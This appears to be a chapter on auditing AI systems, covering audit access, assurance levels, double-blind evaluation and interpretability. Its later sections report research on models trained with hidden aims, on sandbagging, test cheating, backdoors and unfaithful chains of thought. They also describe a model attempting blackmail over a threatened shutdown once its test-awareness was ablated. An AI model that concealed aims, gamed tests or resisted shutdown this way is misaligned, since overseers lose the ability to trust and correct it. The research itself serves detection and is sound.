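Much of the disagreement disappears once the audit has a definite question. O'Neil's method is well suited to finding out whether the office has refused one group more often than another. An auditor needs at least the queries that Cen and Alur demand if the question is whether the current model would break a stated rule, including for kinds of applicant that are new to it. Auditors need the access that Casper and colleagues ask for if they want to find out what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards, or which part of it causes a fault.

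### The audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

A welfare system in Rotterdam shows what wider access can add. From 2017, the Dutch city used a machine-learning model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to PS News (2023), the city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model gave each of roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score. The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed outside auditors found that recipients could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could lead to biased results.

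The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, seeking the training data, model file and code from governments that used such systems. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) recounts that only Rotterdam supplied a model file, after a year of negotiations. The reporters got the training data by luck, because city officials had sent them histograms without realising that the charts' source code contained the data.

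Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED used this material to reconstruct the system and test how it scored people. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a system that scored people on personal details including their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. The WIRED article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, lists being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch among the characteristics that raised a person's score. The reporters concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and that basic flaws made it inaccurate as well as unfair.

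Queries alone could have revealed part of this. If the city had let the reporters submit invented recipients and see the scores, they could have changed "man" to "woman" and seen the score rise. They could not have examined the 12,707 cases from which the model learned that pattern, how the city chose those people for investigation, or how the personal data was processed before scoring. In an account of its methods for the Pulitzer Center, Lighthouse says that access to the code, model and training data let it prove that the discrimination existed and show how it worked.

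When asked, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse could not have learned this by querying the model, and it may matter more than any score for deciding who was at fault.

The Rotterdam case supports O'Neil in one respect, because unequal scores are a fault whatever their cause. But repairing the model, or deciding whether it was worth repairing, required the rest of the material. The city had also stopped using the system two years before the reporters audited it, so the audit came too late for the people the system had already flagged.

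### How much assurance an audit gives

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models, so that readers of an audit report know how far they can rely on it.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
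|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of one system, with token probabilities and filters switched off; some internal documents | most of what the company states, including that its documents match its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | partial access to the internals of important systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
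| AAL-3, high | several years | white-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware inspection; several independent teams; unannounced visits | that nobody has an unknown method of evasion or can break well-studied cryptography |

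At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled tester might still have drawn the ability out. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they are examining is the one in use, and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

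An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents used around $400,000 in computing credits alone, so the AAL-1 estimate may be too low for an audit that involves reading many transcripts.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its chips so that it cannot hide a large training run. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of computation a month, and auditors can confirm what 92 of them were for. A secret run could then have used at most 8 units that month. This calculation requires a complete list of the chips and records that the company cannot falsify. At AAL-4, auditors would also need hardware that can prove what it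 ran, and would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful for reading an audit report, because they require auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusion.

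Even a careful audit's conclusion can become outdated within days. If an auditor approves the benefits office's system in March and the office adds a sentence to the instructions or connects a new database in April, the system may produce different decisions even though its weights are the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn against portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model while the company runs a riskier one internally.

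They therefore want each conclusion to specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it applies to, and to expire when any of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The threshold would need to be low enough to cover the April sentence but high enough that correcting a typing error doesn't require an audit.

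### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Testing through a developer's server also gives the developer the evaluator's questions, which can end up in later models' training data, by design or by accident. A later model may then score well because it was trained on the test questions. The developer could send its weights to the evaluator instead, but it would risk losing valuable property. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to avoid both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of "frontier class".

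The pilot relied on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret in use and can prove what code it ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, who use the term "secure enclave", describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
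2. When the protected environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything that the environment holds in memory. The owner of the computer cannot read the contents, even by examining the memory directly.
3. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes. Producing this signed report is called attestation.
4. The developer and the evaluator each request a report that includes a random number they have just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old one. They check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect.
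5. If everything matches, they send the weights and the test questions through encrypted connections that end inside the environment.
6. Both sides approve the code. The environment runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

Matching hashes show that a particular program is running, but auditors can tell what it does only if someone has built the same software from its public source code and obtained the same hashes. Either side may want to keep some of its own code secret. The design lets them black out parts of it, provided that a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

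Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the software that runs the model, along with a machine in its cloud with a protected Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted these prompts, then decrypted and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

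The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that managed the exchange. OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so it protected nothing secret.

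The assurance that Google could not see the prompts requires more trust in Google than its announcement suggests. Trask and colleagues explain that this kind of protection holds if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the company they were hiding their questions from.

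Trask and colleagues disclose two other gaps. The evaluators could not inspect or check all the code, because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys.

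The pilot shows that competing demands for secrecy don't have to prevent a test, at least for a small model on one machine. Larger models would need protected clusters of machines. Trask and colleagues, some of whom work for the participating organisations, publish no test scores, so the pilot is not evidence that the model is safe. Attestation alone also could not show that Google's customers receive the same weights that were tested.

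The evaluators also saw no more of the model than they would have in an ordinary black-box test. Auditors could in principle use the same technology to run white-box tests on weights they never see, which would answer one of the main objections to wider access. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are currently a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

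Access has limited value if the audited company can influence the conclusion. The Rotterdam reporters chose their own subject, and the city did not control what they published, but they needed nearly two years to obtain the material. By contrast, developers of frontier models usually invite their evaluators, so they can give them access quickly but can also decline to invite them again.

Inconsistent terminology can hide this difference. Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not, as with regulators and journalists. Brundage and colleagues also use "third-party" for independent firms that the company pays, so a report from a "third-party auditor" may come from a firm that depends on the company for its next contract.

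Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and often negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. These contracts can give the developer substantial influence over the evaluation's timing and scope and over what the evaluator may publish. Sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret. An evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one, even if the company never demands a favourable report.

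Funding creates a similar pressure. Evaluation organisations depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Credit-rating agencies are in a comparable position, since the issuers of securities pay for the ratings and can choose among agencies. Brundage and colleagues say that competition for clients also led to rubber-stamping by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis.

Concern for reputation keeps auditors honest only if outsiders can eventually find out that a report was wrong, and confidential audits of secret systems make that difficult. This weakens the usual defence of auditors, which is that they depend on their reputations because no one would value approval from a firm known for giving it easily. Brundage and colleagues agree that an auditor's reputation depends on sound and honest work, but they hold that an auditor's credibility comes from independence. They therefore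 propose an oversight body with power to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

AEF-1, a first set of standards for AI evaluators, forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Other professions go further, for example by treating an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its income. A specialised AI auditor could find such a limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

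Someone other than the audited company could also pay for audits, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on whether such arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend researching them without endorsing any one. They would still require someone other than the audited company to pay from AAL-3 upwards.

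### What audit laws require

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. The auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to Cen and Alur, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per instance, and the enforcing body decides any other penalties.

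This is the kind of outcome audit O'Neil defends, and city rules require historical data wherever there is enough of it. Auditors are not allowed to infer a missing race or sex, so they must exclude applicants who did not state theirs. An employer with thousands of applications may then have too few usable ones for a reliable comparison. In that case, the auditor may use test data, but the rules do not specify how to construct it, and different choices can produce different results. The rules also require statistical significance but leave important parts of the test undefined. In the example of 200 applicants, the choice of presumption alone decided whether the software passed.

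The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and bars auditors from serving the same company for more than ten years in a row. Other laws limit what an audit can examine. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, requires risk assessments from some businesses but explicitly does not require them to reveal trade secrets.

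Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must obtain independent external evaluations, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. They estimate that the specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI safety probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on that work.

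## Finding a model's decision logic in its internals

An auditor with white-box access to the benefits office's language model could read every weight and still not know why it refused the applicant. The office could avoid this by choosing a model whose decision logic people can follow. If it keeps the language model, someone has to work out the reason from the weights and activations, and researchers have only partly learned how to do that.

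### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious consequences for people should be made with readable models. The designer of such a model restricts its form, for example to a short list of rules, so that people can follow the whole computation. Rudin objects above all to the common alternative of training a simpler model to imitate an unreadable one and presenting the imitation as an explanation.

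The imitation cannot match the original everywhere, or the office could use it in place of the original. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which group she is in. Even where the two models agree, they may base the same decision on different facts.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its scores fall steeply between the ages of 20 and 25 and then level off, a straight line fits them badly, and race can account for some of what the line misses because race correlates with age in the data. COMPAS might therefore not use race at all. Rudin's criticism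 doesn't affect the difference in error rates between black and white arrestees, which anyone can calculate without knowing how COMPAS works.

As her best-known evidence on accuracy, Rudin reports that three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching data. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error, compared with 2% of forms with only two entries. Typing errors have sometimes decided whether someone got bail.

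A judge can also see what a short list of rules leaves out. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score includes it will give the crime's seriousness too little weight.

Rudin concludes from this and other projects that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are meaningful facts in a table. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. She suggests that companies still prefer unreadable models partly because nobody has found a way to profit from a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

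*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would similarly allow unreadable models in high-stakes decisions only where they are absolutely necessary, and doubts that they ever are. It classes handwriting recognition and image classification, for which machine learning was originally developed, as low-stakes uses.

This division no longer fits many systems, because high-stakes decisions often begin with text or images. The applicant writes a letter, and nobody has a short list of rules that can extract three yes-or-no facts from every letter. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, brought major gains in computer vision, and that readability is harder to define for images. She thinks designers can still build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. In 2018 she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a completely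 unreadable model, but her evidence came mostly from tables of facts, so we can infer little from it about letters.

Keeping the points rule and using the language model only to extract the facts would not remove the problem entirely. The model might overlook dependants more often in letters by people writing in a second language, and examining the points rule would not reveal the cause, which would be in the network.

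### Why weights do not read as rules

In the points rule, −4 belongs to savings and to nothing else. Training does not attach the weights of a neural network to facts in this way. Suppose a tiny network represents low income (L) and savings (S), each 1 if true and 0 if false, in two activations:

a₁ = L + S
a₂ = L − S

The next layer computes −0.5a₁ + 3.5a₂. For an applicant with low income and savings, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 0, so the result is −1, the same as under the points rule (3 − 4). The network gives the same result as the rule for every combination of the two facts, but neither 3 nor −4 appears in its weights. If an engineer changed 3.5 to 2 to reduce the effect of savings, the points for savings would change from −4 to −2.5, but the points for low income would also fall from 3 to 1.5.

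With two equations, an auditor can recover the rule by hand. A large language model, however, computes thousands of activations for each token in each of dozens of layers. Some units pass on a value only when it exceeds a threshold, so many of the intermediate steps are not simple sums. Models also appear to represent more concepts than they have activations in a layer, so the same activation has to help represent several concepts.

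Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations, instead of examining activations one at a time. In the tiny network, savings correspond to the combination 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂, which is 1 for every applicant with savings and 0 for everyone else. Finding such combinations is difficult when nobody has written down the equations.

### From finding a concept to testing its effect

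A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a score for one concept. To build one for savings, an auditor could run 1,000 letters through the model, label each by whether the applicant has savings, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. In the tiny network, those weights would be 0.5 and −0.5.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) compares probes with other tools. Probes take little compute, but each one measures only a concept the researcher chose beforehand. They can also detect information that the model represents but does not use. A probe might identify letters by non-native speakers with 95% accuracy even though that information has no effect on the model's refusals.

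A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a short list of features. One part of it, the encoder, computes a strength fᵢ of zero or more for each of many features. The other part, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ. In the basic version, training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise the average of

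‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct x perfectly from the first two directions, with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 0.7, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours the single feature. Researchers usually want this, but if the model uses two separate concepts that often occur together, such as savings and bank statements, the autoencoder may merge them.

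The output is a list of numbered features. People or another model must then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The names can be wrong, and the autoencoder may fail to reconstruct some part of x that matters to the decision. Training an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute.

An attribution graph connects such features into a diagram of how a model produced one output from one prompt, showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The usual estimate of a contribution multiplies the feature's strength by the effect, per unit, of a very small change in it. This can mislead where the model has thresholds. If a unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and a feature supplies an input of 5, the output is 2. A small increase in the feature passes through in full, so its estimated contribution is 5, although removing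 it would reduce the output by only 2. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the graph for one refusal may be useless for explaining the next.

Researchers can avoid relying on such estimates by running causal tests, in which they change an activation and observe the output. They can remove a direction (ablation), add to it (steering), or copy in activations from another run (patching). For example, an auditor could write a second version of the applicant's letter that leaves out the savings, run both, and copy the activations in the savings direction from the second run into the first. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.3, that direction contributed to the refusal.

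These tests can also mislead. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) notes that setting an activation to zero is somewhat arbitrary and may misrepresent what a unit does in normal operation. A model may also contain several parts that can do the same job. Removing one then changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it.

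### Auditing games with planted behaviour

It is hard to tell whether an inspection tool works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the tool should find. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask others to find it, so the researchers can check the findings against the behaviour they trained.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the automated scoring used during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the four teams knew the aim in advance and three discovered it. It also reports that black-box access was not enough in a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. These games show that people can find planted aims, but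 one model and four teams are too few to rank the tools, and a team can't play again once it has learned the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models.

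The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a target model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any were correct. The agent repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, so the success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for judging how reliable an audit would be.

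| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| continuing raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| generating the user's next message, with another model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| fixing the first words of the answer, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| any of these three techniques without the other model | 34.5–35.0% |
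| transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were all black-box, and their advantage came from having another model write many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for continuing raw text, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had received the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

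A tool can make an agent perform worse by giving it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a directly relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

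Sparse autoencoders helped substantially in one case, raising detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, because features about governance led the agent to ask about policy. But the target was one of 12 models the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the gain may be larger than an auditor could expect on an unfamiliar model. Two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

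On this evidence, interpretability tools do not generally beat well-organised questioning. A more capable investigator might get a different result, since the agent often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. That would make their targets easier to audit than real ones.

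### Words that a model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool that translates an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never writes them. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each input number affects each output number.

For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in its activations would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. To read an activation vector h, the lens computes

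scores = W · norm(J · h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the part of the model that turns final activations into a score for each token. Averaging over many texts matters because it separates a general disposition to say "fraud" from the circumstances of a particular text. The matrix needs computing only once per layer, so the lens is cheap to use.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a test. The researchers then ablated the directions for words about tests and fiction. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the scenario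 as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

A black-box auditor who ran the scenario 180 times would have seen no blackmail. The ablation is stronger evidence than the word list alone because it shows that these directions affected behaviour. It does not show that recognising the test was the model's only reason for behaving well, since the model still refrained from blackmail in 167 of the 180 altered runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

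Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model with the hidden aim from Marks and colleagues' game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 entries at the start of the model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without that aim. The logit lens, an older method that skips the correction by J, found neither word. The researchers already knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to notice "reward" among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

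Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers, but almost none for the original model. Many of these words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so they could reflect what it had read about as well as what it was about to do.

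The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "savings", "children" and "refuse" does not show how these concepts are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and they do not know why.

Most importantly, some computations bypass the representations that the lens reads. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, when the researchers blocked these representations, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass these representations. If a developer had fine-tuned the office's model on thousands of past refusals, refusing might have become routine enough to bypass them.

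If the lens lists "foreign" while the model reads the applicant's letter, the auditor has good reason to investigate but has not shown discrimination. The auditor should ablate the corresponding direction, run the letter many times with and without it, and compare the refusal rates, then repeat the comparison with pairs of real letters. If the lens lists nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned very little about whether the model discriminates.

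Outsiders can try the method on models with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a post about the research, reproduces a small example on one such model. The experiments on Claude are harder to check because they require its weights, which are not public.

### Three theoretical limits

Some obstacles would remain even with better tools. Much interpretability research tries to find circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they analyse the network. For instance, they have to choose the smallest unit to examine, and they usually assume that each unit performs only one operation.

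Suppose a network refuses an applicant whenever either of two units is active. One unit responds to savings and the other to a certain bank's letterhead, and in the test files the applicants with savings are the same ones who use that bank. An auditor who keeps only one of the units, whichever it is, can reproduce every decision. Two auditors could therefore find different circuits that both pass the test, and give an applicant different reasons for her refusal.

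This limit depends on what counts as a successful explanation. Different explanations can succeed equally well if they only have to reproduce the decisions on a fixed set of files, but a stricter requirement can eliminate some of them. The auditor could write letters that mention savings at another bank, and letters from this bank that don't mention savings. The network would refuse both, which shows that each unit is enough by itself to cause a refusal. Circuits can therefore still be useful when they aren't unique, but an auditor who reports one should also report which alternatives the tests ruled out.

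The computation required is another limit, because even a small network has far too many possible circuits to check one by one. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets of units, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output on even one input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

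Finding a circuit remains hard even in a network with few layers, and even with the kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding one that works for every possible input is harder still. This helps explain why a circuit can look right on the test data and fail on other inputs.

The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that also forms part of most language models. They describe the worst case, so trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests that they do not.

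Auditors can still solve easier versions of the problem. They can efficiently find units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. They can also find a circuit that reproduces a decision, and one unit essential to that circuit. One way is to remove units in a fixed order until the decision changes. The units that remained just before the last removal form the circuit, and the last unit removed is essential to it. With 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 runs. The circuit may contain many unnecessary units, so it is a poor summary of the decision logic, but the essential unit gives the auditor a definite place to intervene.

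The remaining limit is that a dishonest developer may hide a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a developer can add to any model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. For certain training methods, even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect it efficiently. These results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some computations are easy to perform but infeasible to reverse.

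The white-box result applies only to particular training methods, and only when the developer tampers with the random numbers used in training. It does not imply that accidental faults are undetectable, or that all deliberate backdoors are.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels cannot get this kind of protection. If training on those labels taught the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can use the same training method to recognise it too. The defender needs full access to the model and no more labelled examples than the attacker used.

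Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples, and an auditor who has never seen the trigger in use may have none. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem.

If auditors cannot rule out a backdoor by examining the finished weights, they need evidence about who trained the model, what data went in and where the random numbers came from. The benefits office can also have an official check unusual grants and refusals to limit the damage a backdoor could do.

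### Whether partial understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how useful an incomplete account of a model can be. Rudin sets a strict standard, writing, "If a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one cannot trust the explanations", and she thinks the model being explained then can't be trusted either. Adolfi and colleagues are more hopeful. They say their discouraging proofs "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and they recommend looking for questions that are both useful and feasible to answer. Gurnee and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for the Jacobian lens, which they write "can serve as a screening tool for trained-in misalignment".

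The two sides have different uses in mind, screening and certification. A screening tool can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because an auditor can check each lead by changing the activation or testing the system's behaviour. False leads take time to check, and in AuditBench some tools hindered the agent more than they helped it. But a fault confirmed this way is real even if much of the model remains unexplained. Certification requires the far stronger claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, which no existing inspection method can support.

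The refused applicant, by contrast, needs the reason for one particular decision. A wrong explanation could lead her to use her appeal to dispute the wrong fact. Rudin's standard is the right one for her, and the office can meet it only by using a rule she can read to make the decision.

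## Whether a model's written reasons explain its decisions

The office could also have the language model write out its reasons. Suppose the model writes "The applicant has savings and is therefore not eligible", followed by "refuse". The applicant can read that sentence and dispute it, but it may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at the refusal. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it names what produced the output. A refusal can be unfair even when the stated reason is faithful, for example if the applicant's spelling caused the refusal and the model gave that as its reason.

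### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. If the model writes that the applicant's income over twelve months is €9,400, it can use that total in its decision. But the letter also remains in the input, and the model can compute "refuse" directly from it. The model's activations may favour a refusal before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then only justify that refusal.

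An explanation that the office requests after a decision cannot have affected that decision. The model receives the letter, its own refusal and the question "Why?", and writes a likely continuation. Official letters mention savings far more often than spelling, so a model trained on them will tend to cite savings whatever caused the refusal. Ordinary training does not check these answers against the computation that produced the decision.

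Chains of thought read like explanations, and many researchers treat them as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an Oxford paper that disputes this practice, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset. It estimates that 244 of them treated the text as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

### Measuring faithfulness with hints

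Researchers usually can't tell whether a stated reason is the real one, so they plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and records its answers. The experimenter then asks each question again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A professor believes the answer is C". In 200 cases the model switches to the suggested option, and in 50 of those the reasoning text says that the hint played a part. Measured faithfulness is

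50 / 200 = 25%.

The other 800 cases do not count, because the hint made no visible difference to the answer.

Some of the 200 answers may have changed by chance. If 60 of the 1,000 answers would differ on a second run anyway, and these are spread evenly over the three other options, about 20 will match the hint by chance. Leaving out those 20 raises the result to 50/180, or about 28%.

A low score shows that the model's written reasons often omit a known cause. A high score is harder to interpret because the experimenter checked for only one cause. The written reasons could mention the professor every time and still leave out everything else that affected the answers.

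### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the final answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of the affected answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a reader can't assume that a long one is faithful. Where reinforcement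 learning had increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, the chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

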